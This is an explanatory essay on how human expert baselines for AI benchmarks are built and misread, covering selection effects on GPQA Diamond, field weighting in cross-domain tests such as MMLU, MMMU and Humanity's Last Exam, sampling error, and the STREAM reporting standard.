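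This makes OpenAI's 70% the most useful of the three figures for Diamond, because its experts didn't help choose the questions. Their lower score fits the selection effect, though they may also have been less closely matched to the questions or had less time. OpenAI didn't state in its announcement how many experts took part, how long they had or whether they could look things up.

The same rule lowers the non-experts' score. If three people guess at random on four-option questions and the benchmark maker keeps only the questions that at most one of them gets right, their average score on the remaining questions is about 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A low non-expert score on Diamond is therefore partly a result of the rule.

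Selecting questions that models find hard can lower the human score in the same way. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether AI models can tell an original machine-learning research design from an altered version. Its validators picked the original on 123 of 210 items (59%), but the paper warns against treating this as human performance, partly because the sample deliberately over-represented items that were hard for models. The validators were right on 51% of the 79 items in the hardest group and 63% of the rest. If such hard items made up only a tenth of the full benchmark, the validators' weighted score would be about 62%.

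People also score higher when a test keeps only the questions they agree on. Declerck and colleagues describe a study of GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, that looked only at questions all five annotators answered the same way. The gap between people and AI systems widened by more than 3 points on average. Declerck and colleagues take this as a sign that unclear questions had held people back, but part of the widening must come from selection, since five people who agree are usually right. The study also found that on some tasks the AI systems scored lower on the unanimous questions than on the full test. This is better evidence of faulty questions, because it suggests that the systems had learned quirks of the answer key that careful readers would not share.

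### What a score of 96% implies

In 2024, whether AI had overtaken experts on GPQA Diamond depended on which expert score people used. OpenAI announced that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" based on its score of 77–78%, which was above the score of OpenAI's own experts but below the validators' 81%. Vals AI measured o1 at 73.2%, about 3 points ahead of OpenAI's experts and well within the margin of error for 198 questions. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

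Current models score far above all three figures. Artificial Analysis reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, followed by 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Vals AI stopped testing new models on Diamond because scores had levelled off near the top, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place at 95.5%. The research group Epoch AI had already described GPQA as "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). Diamond has 198 questions, so the difference between 95.5% and 96.3% is fewer than two questions.

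Scores this high are also evidence of how accurate the answer key is. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions for research on supervising AI, cites an estimate that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's keys are correct. It argues that 74% is probably too low, because OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.7%, which would be difficult if more than 12.3% of the keys were wrong. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's score suggests that at most about seven keys are wrong. The true number could be higher, because a model can also match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the question's author or by having seen the published answers during training.

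The 74% probably comes from the full benchmark, where *Prompting Science Report 1* describes it as the experts' score after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. An expert who admits a mistake is confirming the answer key, so on this reading experts endorsed at least 74% of the answers and did not settle whether the rest were correct. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* instead describes the discounted questions as flawed, which would be evidence against the key. Either way, Diamond's key should be more accurate than the full set's, since a wrong answer normally enters Diamond only if both expert validators make the same mistake as the question writer.

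None of the published expert scores measures what a group could do on Diamond. If five people with the accuracy of OpenAI's experts voted on each question, and their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would score about 91%. That is well above o1's score and about 5 points below GPT-6 Astra's. Shared errors would lower the group's score, though more voters or experts better matched to the questions could raise it.

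## Why a cross-domain benchmark has no single human ceiling

A cross-domain benchmark averages results on questions from several fields into one score. Nobody is an expert in all of those fields, so the human score depends on who answers the questions in each one. It also depends on how many questions the benchmark maker includes from each field. Two benchmark makers who recruit the same experts could publish human scores more than 20 points apart without either making a mistake.

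### The human score as a weighted sum

For a benchmark that covers n fields, the human score is:

human score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here w₁ is the share of questions from field 1, and a₁ is the accuracy on those questions of whoever answers them. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose a benchmark covers statistics, medicine and machine learning. In their own fields, statisticians get 80% of the questions right, physicians 75% and machine-learning researchers 70%. Outsiders score 40% in statistics, 35% in medicine and 45% in machine learning. If each field supplies a third of the questions, a panel whose members answer only the questions in their own field scores (80 + 75 + 70)/3 = 75%. A statistician who answers everything alone scores (80 + 35 + 45)/3 ≈ 53%.

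The table gives the same people's scores for four mixes of questions:

| Statistics / medicine / machine learning | Panel | Statistician | Physician | Machine-learning researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 75% | 53% | 53% | 48% |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 77% | 64% | 48% | 45% |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 75% | 46% | 62% | 43% |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 73% | 50% | 50% | 57% |

An AI model that scores 60% in every field also scores 60% on every mix of questions. It never beats the panel, but it beats all three people when the fields have equal shares. It loses to the statistician when most questions are about statistics and to the physician when most are medical.

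The panel's score moves much less than the individuals' scores because its accuracies in the three fields are close together. Replacing a tenth of the benchmark's questions, all from medicine, with statistics questions changes a score by a tenth of the difference between the accuracies in those two fields. This adds 4.5 points to the statistician's score and half a point to the panel's.

The more fields a benchmark has, the less it helps to be an expert in one of them. With 100 equally sized fields, someone who scores 75% in their own and 40% elsewhere gets just over 40% overall, while a panel with one such specialist per field still gets 75%. Real specialists would do somewhat better, since an immunologist, for example, also knows a fair amount of microbiology.

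AI models seem to be less specialised than people. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) analysed 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which sorts its questions into eight broad fields. The field labels explained only 3.5% of the main variation in the answers, close to the roughly 3.1% that chance produced in simulations where each model had a single general ability. A model that is better at chemistry is therefore usually better at the humanities too, although the analysis could have missed small differences between fields. Changing the mix of questions changes which person comes first in the table, but it should have little effect on which model comes first. Sharma and colleagues did not test any people, but their result suggests that a single total score describes a model better than it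 describes a specialist.

### How finely to divide the fields

A panel's score also depends on what counts as a field. In the example, a cardiologist who answers a question about skin disease counts as a matched expert, because both belong to medicine. Suppose instead that medicine has ten equally sized specialties, and that physicians score 90% in their own specialty and 73% in the others. They average about 75% if any physician may answer any medical question, and 90% if each question goes to the right specialist.

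It is hard to say how finely a benchmark should divide fields when matching questions to experts. A question about fungal rashes could go to any dermatologist, or to one of the few who study only these rashes. In the extreme case, the best-matched person is the question's author, who scores 100% because the answer key records the author's own answer. The score of a matched-expert panel is therefore undefined until the benchmark maker specifies how finely to divide the fields.

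In practice, benchmark makers compromise. *MMSci* (2024), a benchmark about figures in scientific papers, merged 72 subject categories into 18 groups to balance broad coverage against specificity. It tested people in only the ten groups for which the recruitment platform Prolific could supply people with PhDs, so the weighted sum has no human accuracy for the other eight.

### The cost of a full panel

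Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions in more than 100 subjects, or at most about 25 per subject on average. If one expert answers the 25 questions in her subject and gets 70% right, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 25) ≈ 0.18

The annotator's accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 88%. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points either way would take about 320 questions per subject, or more than 32,000 in all.

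The panel's total is much more precise, because the errors of 100 experts largely cancel out. Its margin of error is about 2 points, or about 3 if experts in the same subject typically differ by 10 points. A benchmark maker could therefore say with some confidence that a model is ahead of the panel overall, but not in which subjects. For readers who care about only five of the subjects, the panel's score would be based on 125 answers and have a margin of error of about 8 points.

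Experts' time is expensive too. If each question takes an hour, answering all 2,500 questions once would take more than a year of full-time work, divided among 100 people whom someone has to find and vet. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time just on building SciPredict's 405 questions about experimental results, or about 18 hours per question. Those questions cover 33 subfields, with about 12 in each, too few to tell whether its physicists or its biologists were better at predicting results in a particular speciality.

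### MMLU's two human figures

MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, has two widely quoted human scores, 34.5% and 89.8%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues obtained the lower score by testing Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, whom they call "unspecialized humans" (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). With four options per question, someone could get 34.5% by knowing about one answer in eight and guessing the rest.

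Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the higher score without having experts sit the test. They used 95th-percentile scores, which only the top 5% of candidates exceed, from the real examinations that some of the questions prepare for. For the United States Medical Licensing Examination, that score is around 87%. Where they could not find such a figure, they made "an educated guess". They combined the figures for each subject to get 89.8%.

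This figure describes a matched-expert panel in which each accuracy belongs to a different strong candidate, none of whom answered MMLU's questions. The standard is high because top candidates have usually revised for months, and an ordinary doctor or lawyer some years into practice would probably do worse. The figure is also uncertain because it relies partly on guesses. If the guesses covered half of the questions and were 10 points too high on average, the true figure would be about 85%.

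A score from a real examination also depends on that examination's answer key, which is probably more accurate than MMLU's. A later audit found that about a third of the answers in MMLU's virology key were wrong, so a virologist who was always right would score only about two thirds on those questions.

The 55-point gap between the two human scores is therefore a poor measure of what expertise adds. It compares ordinary people's average score with an estimate for the best candidates, and the crowd workers may also have tried less hard. An AI model that scored 60% would be far above one human score and far below the other, but neither score measures how a single physician would do on all 57 subjects.

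MMLU's mix of questions partly reflects what was easy to find free online. Each subject has at least 100 of the 14,079 test questions, and the other 8,000 or so are spread unevenly among them. The mix affects AI scores too. GPT-3 scored 69% on American foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, so more questions about foreign policy would have raised its average of 43.9%.

### A panel of students

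The human scores for MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions that mostly include images, come closer to measurements of an expert panel. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) recruited 90 final-year university students, three for each of 30 subjects. Each student answered the 30 questions in their own subject and could consult textbooks. The published scores are 76.2% for the "worst" expert, 82.6% for the "medium" one and 88.6% for the "best".

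Each of these figures must combine scores from students in different subjects, presumably the lowest, middle or highest scorer in each, because no student answered more than 30 of the 900 questions. Luck could explain most of the spread. If all three students in every subject would average 82.5% in the long run, the lowest scorers on a 30-question test would still average about 77% and the highest about 88% by chance. The effect of chance is somewhat smaller if some questions are much harder than others, because all three students answer the same ones. The 88.6% is therefore weak evidence that any group of students could perform at that level. MMSci has the same problem because it reports only the best expert's score in each field.

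The students answered MMMU's validation set, in which every subject has the same number of questions. The main test set of 10,500 questions is uneven, with 2,784 from technology and engineering but only 947 from the humanities and social sciences. LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open model that did much better in the humanities than in engineering, scored 51.1% on the validation set and 44.7% on the test set. With the six broad disciplines weighted equally, its test score would have been 48.7%. A model's test score is therefore not directly comparable with the students' 82.6%, because the two sets differ in their mix of subjects and possibly in difficulty.

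Matched experts may also do better in some subjects than in others, so even a panel's score would depend on the mix of subjects. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), a harder version of MMMU, estimates low, medium and high human scores for each subject. The low estimates are 90% in marketing but 67% in both mathematics and design. With only about 20 marketing questions and 21 mathematics questions, these gaps could be partly luck. The mathematics estimate rises from 14 correct answers at the low level to 19 at both the medium and high levels.

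### Humanity's Last Exam and its missing human score

Nobody seems to have published a score for experts on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues' preprint and the *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, list only AI models in their results tables and give no human score in their main text. The *Nature* version nevertheless describes "a marked gap" between the models and "the expert human frontier".

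That gap is an inference from how the organisers built the exam. A specialist wrote each question and supplied its answer, so presumably at least one person could answer it, while the models of the time mostly failed. This is a reasonable argument that people can answer the questions, apart from those with wrong answer keys. But it relies on each question's own author being able to answer it, so it doesn't show how well another specialist in the same subject would do.

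Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, but gives no source. The figure is hard to reconcile with the exam makers' own audits, in which experts still disputed about 15% of the key's answers after discussing them with the question writers. An expert who disagreed with the key that often would score at most about 85%. We also can't treat the remaining 85% as a human score, because an auditor who got a question wrong and then accepted the writer's explanation no longer counted as disagreeing.

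*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) records scores, confidence and completion times for a control group and a treatment group on some of the exam's questions. But the study measures how much AI models help novices with biology, so its results can't stand in for those of a panel of experts in 100 subjects.

Even with perfect data on each field, an individual's score would depend heavily on the exam's mix of subjects. Mathematics supplies 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, and engineering 4%. Suppose a specialist scores 80% in their own broad field and 5% everywhere else. A mathematician would then get 36%, a biologist 13% and an engineer 8%, while a panel with a specialist in every field would get 80%. GPT-5's score of 25.3% in the *Nature* version is higher than the biologist's and the engineer's but lower than the mathematician's. The 80% and 5% accuracies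 are invented, and 80% is probably too generous for a mathematician facing every branch of the subject. But the subject shares are real, and they give mathematicians a large advantage.

Zhai and colleagues, who tried to repair the exam's faulty questions, note that people often reduce its results to a single accuracy figure. This may lose little detail for a model, but with a single human figure for the same exam, readers couldn't tell whether it came from mathematicians, engineers or a panel.

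### Questions chosen to suit each expert

A benchmark maker can give each expert only the questions that suit their speciality. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, used this design. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts scored 21.1% on the test's text-only questions, and the AI model Beam scored 52%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a similar test about human pathogens. It reports that a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists who answered questions tailored to their own areas.

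These scores show that a matched expert's accuracy can be far below the 75% or 90% that people tend to assume. A benchmark maker who made educated guesses for missing expert scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for MMLU, could be very wrong on questions like these.

Tailored questions eliminate outsiders' answers, but the results still need to be weighted correctly. If the benchmark maker averages all the answers together, each field counts in proportion to how many answers its experts gave. In the three-field example with equal shares, suppose statisticians volunteer more readily and supply 60% of the answers, with 20% from each of the other groups. The raw average is then 77%, although the panel's score on the benchmark is 75%. The benchmark maker can correct this by averaging within each field first and then weighting each field by its share of the benchmark.

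It is harder to correct for experts who answer different questions within a field. One biologist may get an easy set and another a hard one, so the experts' ranking, and therefore the median, depends partly on which questions they received. The *Beam* report notes that the human score on the pathogen test comes from subsets specific to each expert, whereas the models attempt the whole test. If the subsets omit questions that had no suitable expert, the human and model scores also cover different material.

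### Questions that join two fields

The weighted sum assumes that every question belongs to one field. Some questions need knowledge from two fields and may have no matched expert.

Suppose a question about a clinical trial requires a correct statistical step and a correct medical one, and that people handle each step as accurately as they answer ordinary questions in that field. If success on one step is independent of success on the other, a statistician gets both right 28% of the time (0.80 × 0.35) and a physician 30% of the time (0.75 × 0.40). If they work together and each handles the step in their own field, they succeed 60% of the time (0.80 × 0.75). A panel that sends each question to one person would score about 30%, half of what the pair could achieve. Working together has its own difficulties, though, since the statistician has to know which medical facts to ask for.

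Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) built *IDRBench* from papers that combine disciplines, such as one on diagnosing children's brain tumours that draws on biology and computer science. In one task, an AI model reads the titles and abstracts of two papers from different disciplines and decides whether combining them is a promising idea. The answer key lists "yes" for pairs that a real paper combined and "no" for pairs that the researchers made at random. There are about ten random pairs for every real one.

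Nine students, from final-year undergraduates to second-year doctoral students, identified the 335 real examples. Their expertise was mostly in AI, robotics and engineering. Nearly 55% of the examples combine computing and engineering with physics, quantitative biology or a subject outside the main categories, such as medicine or law. For many of these, the students were probably experts in only one of the two fields. Shen and colleagues kept an example only if two students agreed on it. This guards against slips, but two engineers can still agree about a biology paper that neither fully understands.

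IDRBench has no human score on these tasks, but three people checked 70 of the random pairs and judged about 5.8% of them plausible. With ten random pairs for every real one, someone who recognised every plausible idea would often accept pairs that the key marks as wrong, and would get a macro F1 of only about 0.87. The best model in the study scored 0.86, so it may have been close to the highest score the key allows. Because this estimate rests on only 70 pairs, the limit could reasonably be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.94.

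People's opinions of AI-written research ideas seem to depend on how well they know the material. Six of IDRBench's annotators rated 60 ideas and gave the abstracts an average of almost 4 out of 5 for correctly integrating the two papers. Shen and colleagues also generated proposals from the published work of 56 researchers in nine disciplines and asked those researchers to rate them. Of 80 ratings for integration, 34 were a 1 or a 2, and 31 were a 4 or a 5. The proposals and rating forms differed, so this is only weak evidence that the annotators were too lenient. Each researcher was an authority on the work used to generate the proposal but usually not on the other discipline, so even these researchers were usually not experts on the whole idea.

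Training more people in two fields would help, but some benchmarks require expertise in more than two. In *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) argue that writing a benchmark takes knowledge of the subject, machine learning, statistics and software development, which "almost never sit in the same person". They offer no data, and they are discussing people who write benchmarks rather than answer them. Still, a test that asked people to do that work would have very few experts with all four kinds of knowledge to recruit.

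### Panel or individual

In the three-field example with equal shares, a model that scores 60% is above every individual and 15 points below the panel. The case for comparing it with the panel is that people with a hard question usually consult a specialist. A patient with a rash sees a dermatologist, so it is little reassurance that a model knows more about skin than the average statistician. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the model already employs specialists in many fields. Yue and colleagues make a similar choice for MMMU. They start from a definition of expert-level AI as reaching "at least 90th percentile of skilled adults", and turn to college examinations because these assess people who specialise in each discipline.

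The argument for using an individual's score as the human ceiling is that no one person performs at the panel's level. A rural family doctor may have no colleague to ask, and a small company may have one analyst for everything. Consulting specialists also costs money and takes time.

The panel's score also relies on the benchmark maker's field labels to send each question to the right specialist. Without those labels, someone has to choose the specialist. If a tenth of the questions went to an outsider by mistake, the panel in the example would score 71.5% instead of 75%. Such mistakes are likely when the person asking doesn't understand the question, as with the StatQA participants who mistook a question about two categories for one about correlation.

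Individuals can also look things up, which narrows the gap by raising their scores. Suppose web access adds 20 points to people's accuracy outside their own fields and 5 points within them. The panel then scores 80%, the statistician and the physician 68%, and the machine-learning researcher 63%. The model, which scores 60% without web access, no longer beats any of them, though web access might raise its score too.

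For most practical decisions, the panel seems the better comparison. Individuals are too easy to beat on a test with many fields, because almost all of the questions are outside any one person's training. The model that scores 60% beats all three people overall, but each of them beats it by 10 to 20 points in their own field. Its breadth is still useful, particularly for problems that cross fields, but calling it "better than every expert we tested" would mislead most readers.

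The panel's total can also mislead. A model that scores 95% in statistics, 90% in medicine and 45% in machine learning averages 77% and beats the panel, even though machine-learning researchers score 25 points higher than the model in their own field. Benchmark makers can avoid this by publishing human scores for each field, with the number of people and questions used to calculate them. The head of a medical statistics unit could then weight statistics and medicine equally and ignore machine learning. With the accuracies in the example, the panel would score 77.5% on that mix, and the statistician and the physician would each score 57.5% alone.

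## What it takes to show that a model exceeds human experts

Suppose a developer gives an AI model 300 toxicology questions and pays ten toxicologists to answer 30 of them each. The model matches the answer key on 82% of the questions and the toxicologists on 71%, so the developer announces that the model exceeds human experts. That conclusion follows only with five further premises:

1. The ten people represent the experts named in the announcement.
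2. They and the model faced the same questions under comparable conditions.
3. The answer key is right where their answers differ.
4. The 11-point gap is larger than sampling error would produce.
5. The average reflects the parts of toxicology that matter to the reader.

If one of these premises is false, the model may still be better than toxicologists, but the two percentages are not good evidence that it is.

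### Ten people and a profession

The toxicologists who accept the job may be recent graduates who need the money, while readers of the announcement probably picture the people who advise poison centres. The developer can narrow the claim to "ten toxicologists with doctorates and at least five years' experience". That makes a weaker headline, but a hospital that employs similar people could use the result.

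Who the ten toxicologists were matters even though the model beat them all. If they were a random sample of the profession, and each score perfectly measured that person's ability, the result would show, with 95% confidence, only that the model beats at least 74% of toxicologists. To raise that figure to 95%, the model would have to beat everyone in a random sample of 59. The ten came from one university department, so they aren't a random sample, and the result is even weaker evidence about the profession.

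### The same questions, under comparable conditions

AI developers publish their safety tests in model reports, which often cover whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models on six such benchmarks but gave no human scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added expert scores from other publications. Gemini outscored the experts on three benchmarks and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

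On one of the six, the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts took a harder version in which they had to identify every correct option, while the model had to choose only one. Reed and colleagues point this out and give scores for two OpenAI models in both formats. Both o3 and o1 scored 59% when they had to choose one option, but o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% when they had to find every correct option. The sets of questions also differed slightly, but a change of 15 to 24 points could easily create or hide a lead over experts.

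Kang and colleagues tested people and 20 models on 960 questions about images. Thirteen models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. A change to the test affects the comparison less if it applies to both people and models. On some of the questions, Kang and colleagues had cut the answer options to two. Restoring the original options, up to five per question, lowered people's accuracy by 16 to 21 points and the models' by 18 to 26.

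A developer has to test people and models under conditions that suit the claim, but those conditions don't have to be identical. This answers the objection that identical conditions are impossible because a model reads a long paper in seconds and a toxicologist can telephone a colleague. The developer can test both closed-book to compare what they remember, but should give both their usual tools and report the time and cost when comparing how well they do the job.

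Effort is harder to equalise. A developer may try several prompts and keep the best of several answers, while each toxicologist gets one attempt for a flat fee. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for these evaluations, notes that people also need enough time, suitable tools and good incentives to perform at their best. Without these, the human score will be too low. In a weapons evaluation, a low human score overstates the model's danger, which is arguably safer than understating it, but in an advertisement for a medical chatbot it overstates the product's competence and puts patients at risk.

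### The key where the answers differ

The 300 toxicology questions might divide like this:

| | Toxicologist matches the key | Toxicologist misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model matches the key | 186 | 60 |
| Model misses | 27 | 27 |

The model's lead is 60 − 27 = 33 questions. If the key is wrong on 17 of the 60 questions that it scored as correct only for the model, and the toxicologists were right on all 17, the lead disappears, because each correction takes a mark from the model and gives one to the toxicologists. Those 17 questions are less than 6% of the test, which is below the error rate that auditors estimated for MMLU. An ordinary number of wrong keys could therefore account for the whole lead if the errors were concentrated in this way.

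The developer can fairly reply that errors in the answer key probably don't explain the model's lead over experts, because such errors usually shrink a real lead. The exception is when the model makes the same mistakes as the key, which could happen if, for instance, the model and the question's author both learned from the same faulty web page.

A blind check would settle most of the doubt. Independent toxicologists could judge the competing answers without knowing which came from the model or which the key lists. They would only need to check 114 questions, or 38% of the test, because both sides matched the key on the other 186, and an error in the key there would lower both scores equally. Outsiders often lack the information to check a benchmark at all. In October 2026, Epoch AI published verdicts on four benchmarks, rating one as verified and three as flawed, but it had too little information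 to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

### Sampling error from questions and from people

A different set of 300 questions would have produced a different gap. If b is the share of questions that only the model got right, c is the share that only the toxicologists got right, and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the gap is:

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n] = √[(0.20 + 0.09 − 0.11²) / 300] ≈ 0.030

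The margin of error is about twice that, or 6 points, which is smaller than the 11-point lead. But this margin doesn't account for the choice of toxicologists, and a different ten would have produced a different gap. If toxicologists' true accuracies typically differ by 10 points, choosing ten of them adds a standard error of 10/√10 ≈ 3.2 points. Combining the two sources of error gives a margin of about 9 points, which is still smaller than the lead, so the lead is probably real.

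With only three toxicologists answering 100 questions each, the margin grows to about 13 points, and the lead could be zero. Adding questions hardly helps, since even 3,000 would leave a margin of about 11 points, as large as the lead. Many published comparisons have this weakness, including StatQA's, which had three people in each group.

Developers also run many benchmarks and may publicise the ones their model wins. A model that is exactly as good as the experts on ten benchmarks still has a 22% chance of showing a statistically significant lead on at least one. To discourage developers from choosing a favourable interpretation afterwards, STREAM gives full credit only if they state which scores would count as strong evidence and whether they decided this before running the test.

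### What the average leaves out

An average score can hide a weakness within one profession as easily as across several. If 100 of the 300 questions are about treating poisoned patients, the model could score 62% on those and 92% on the rest, and still average 82%. Toxicologists who score 71% on both parts would beat the model by 9 points on treatment, the part that matters to an emergency department.

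Models' strengths can differ in the same way. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on an index that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version, so a programmer who looked only at the overall index would have picked the weaker model for software engineering.

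Separate scores for each part of toxicology would answer this objection, but they are less certain. With 100 treatment questions, the margin of error from the questions alone is about 10 points, so the toxicologists' 9-point lead on treatment could be due to chance. If the test spans several professions, the developer also has to say whether the human score comes from an individual or a matched-expert panel.

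### What developers and benchmark makers report

Readers can check these premises only if researchers publish the details. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, made a checklist from research on measurement and AI evaluation and applied it to 115 human baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. STREAM cites the review as evidence that small samples are a frequent problem and that some reports call a model "above human average" without making clear how expert the people were.

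Kang and colleagues audited the 101 papers behind a widely used collection of benchmarks for questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested, and 21 gave both. Only one paper mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues call this a gap in documentation, since some researchers may have tested people well without describing how. Without those details, however, readers can't tell whether a model beat people under fair conditions.

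STREAM is an attempt to fix this for chemistry and biology. Its rules for human baselines have three parts, each with a minimum and a higher standard for full credit:

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number of people, their fields, and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them, and anything likely to bias the sample |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | Margin of error, reasons for choosing that summary, and any differences from the model's test |
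| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated participants, and the time they typically spent |

All of this has to appear in the model report itself, because a developer gets no credit for details that are only in the original benchmark paper. STREAM includes an invented example of good practice, in which 15 experts with doctorates average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The example also discloses that 13 of the 15 are based in the United States. Even this baseline has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it would be too imprecise to confirm that a model has a small lead over experts.

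A developer may leave out the human baseline but has to explain why. According to STREAM, most good reasons will probably be either that testing people is infeasible, for instance because of cost, law or safety, or that it would be uninformative. A human score is uninformative if the task is trivial for people or if weaker models are already far ahead of experts. In either case, the developer must provide another way to interpret the model's score, such as thresholds set by a panel of specialists. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could still comply with a weak baseline, such as one from two unmotivated students, by describing it fully.

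Reed and colleagues, all three of whom helped to write STREAM, applied it to model reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Readers therefore couldn't tell from any of the reports whether the difference between the model and the experts was larger than sampling error. Each company left out something that at least one competitor published, so the omissions were probably easy to fix. Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports, and they have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

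### Better baselines, field by field

The most direct remedy is to test more experts, in each field separately, and publish every answer. Only this remedy still addresses the original question of whether the model knows more than toxicologists do. Human performance changes slowly, so a developer can compare next year's model with the same toxicologists, which STREAM counts as an advantage over comparisons with the latest models. Publishing every answer also lets other researchers calculate the best individual's score, the score of a majority vote or the score for a different mix of subjects without testing anyone again.

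The cost is manageable for one field. If 59 toxicologists each spent ten minutes on each of 30 questions, they would work 295 hours in total. At $200 an hour, the rate in STREAM's invented example, that would cost $59,000. For a benchmark with 100 fields, the same work would cost $5.9 million, excluding any checks of the answer key. A narrow field may also have fewer than 59 willing specialists.

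Models may improve so quickly that they pass the expert baseline before all the experts have finished the test. The baseline would still show when models passed experts and by how much, but this possibility is a reason to spend money first on fields where the result is in doubt. A rough pilot with five experts would show whether the model is 40 points behind them, 40 points ahead, or close enough to justify a full study.

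### Comparing models only with each other

Developers could instead drop the human reference and report only whether a new model beats older ones. In a May 2026 essay, Epoch AI says reasoning benchmarks usually consist of text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within hours. It considers this design obsolete because models now do too well on such questions, and recommends dropping at least one of these requirements. One option is to set problems well above the experts' level.

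A human ceiling has to be precise only when the model's score falls within the range where the ceiling might be. If the next model scores 97% in toxicology, it will beat the best toxicologists whether they would score 75% or 90%. Its lead over the ten toxicologists' 71% would be 26 points, which is more than a 13-point margin of error and a 10-point loss from poor motivation combined. On GPQA Diamond, the best models are already well above every published expert score, so paying for a more exact human score there would be hard to justify.

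A large lead doesn't make up for every fault, however. A model that has memorised the answers can score 97% whatever its ability, so a larger gap is no reassurance. A large lead on exam-style questions also doesn't show that the model can treat a patient. The argument is strongest when the questions are new, the answer key has been checked carefully, and the claim is limited to questions of that kind.

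Testing models on unsolved problems avoids many of these difficulties. Epoch AI has collected mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, and whose solutions a computer program can check. If a model solves one, it doesn't matter whether a sample of ten mathematicians represents the profession, because any mathematician had the chance to solve it. The model also cannot have memorised an answer key, because there isn't one. However, a solution is much less impressive if three specialists once spent a week on the problem than if hundreds have worked on it for decades. Each solution also shows only that a model went beyond experts on one problem, not how often it would do so.

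Optimisation tasks, such as making a numerical program run faster, have no natural top score. There may be a human record, but benchmark makers can keep comparing models after one breaks it.

For ordinary tasks, leaving out the human reference can hide how good or bad the models are. STREAM warns of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each report shows only a modest gain over the previous model while the absolute level becomes worrying. In a mild example, the Gemini 2.5 Pro report showed that the model was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models, but not that it had outperformed human experts on some biology and chemistry tests.

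A model can clearly outperform other models and still be far behind human experts. Mantell and Stewart describe Epoch AI's tests of models on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its games and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. The best human players win an estimated 85%, and both models would still be far behind if the true figure were 70%.

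Model scores also have measurement problems. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no second score to check it against. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. A two-point lead over a rival model may therefore come from the way someone ran the test. Dropping the human baseline avoids the difficulties of testing people, but it doesn't make small differences between models reliable.

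### Experts as graders

Much professional work has no single right answer, so experts can contribute more by judging the results than by sitting a test. A toxicologist who reads a treatment plan can notice that it would work but that no hospital could carry it out in time. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues for choosing tasks that people do at work and regularly checking how well AI does them, even though the judgements are subjective. The result bears directly on whether the work is good enough for an employer to use.

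Existing institutions can supply the graders and the standards. Epoch AI points to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for the human contestants. It suggests that AI systems could also try to win a best-paper award or publish a law review article. The Olympiad comparison meets the equal-treatment premise unusually well, but the contestants are school students and there are only six problems a year.

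Epoch AI has since tested models on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

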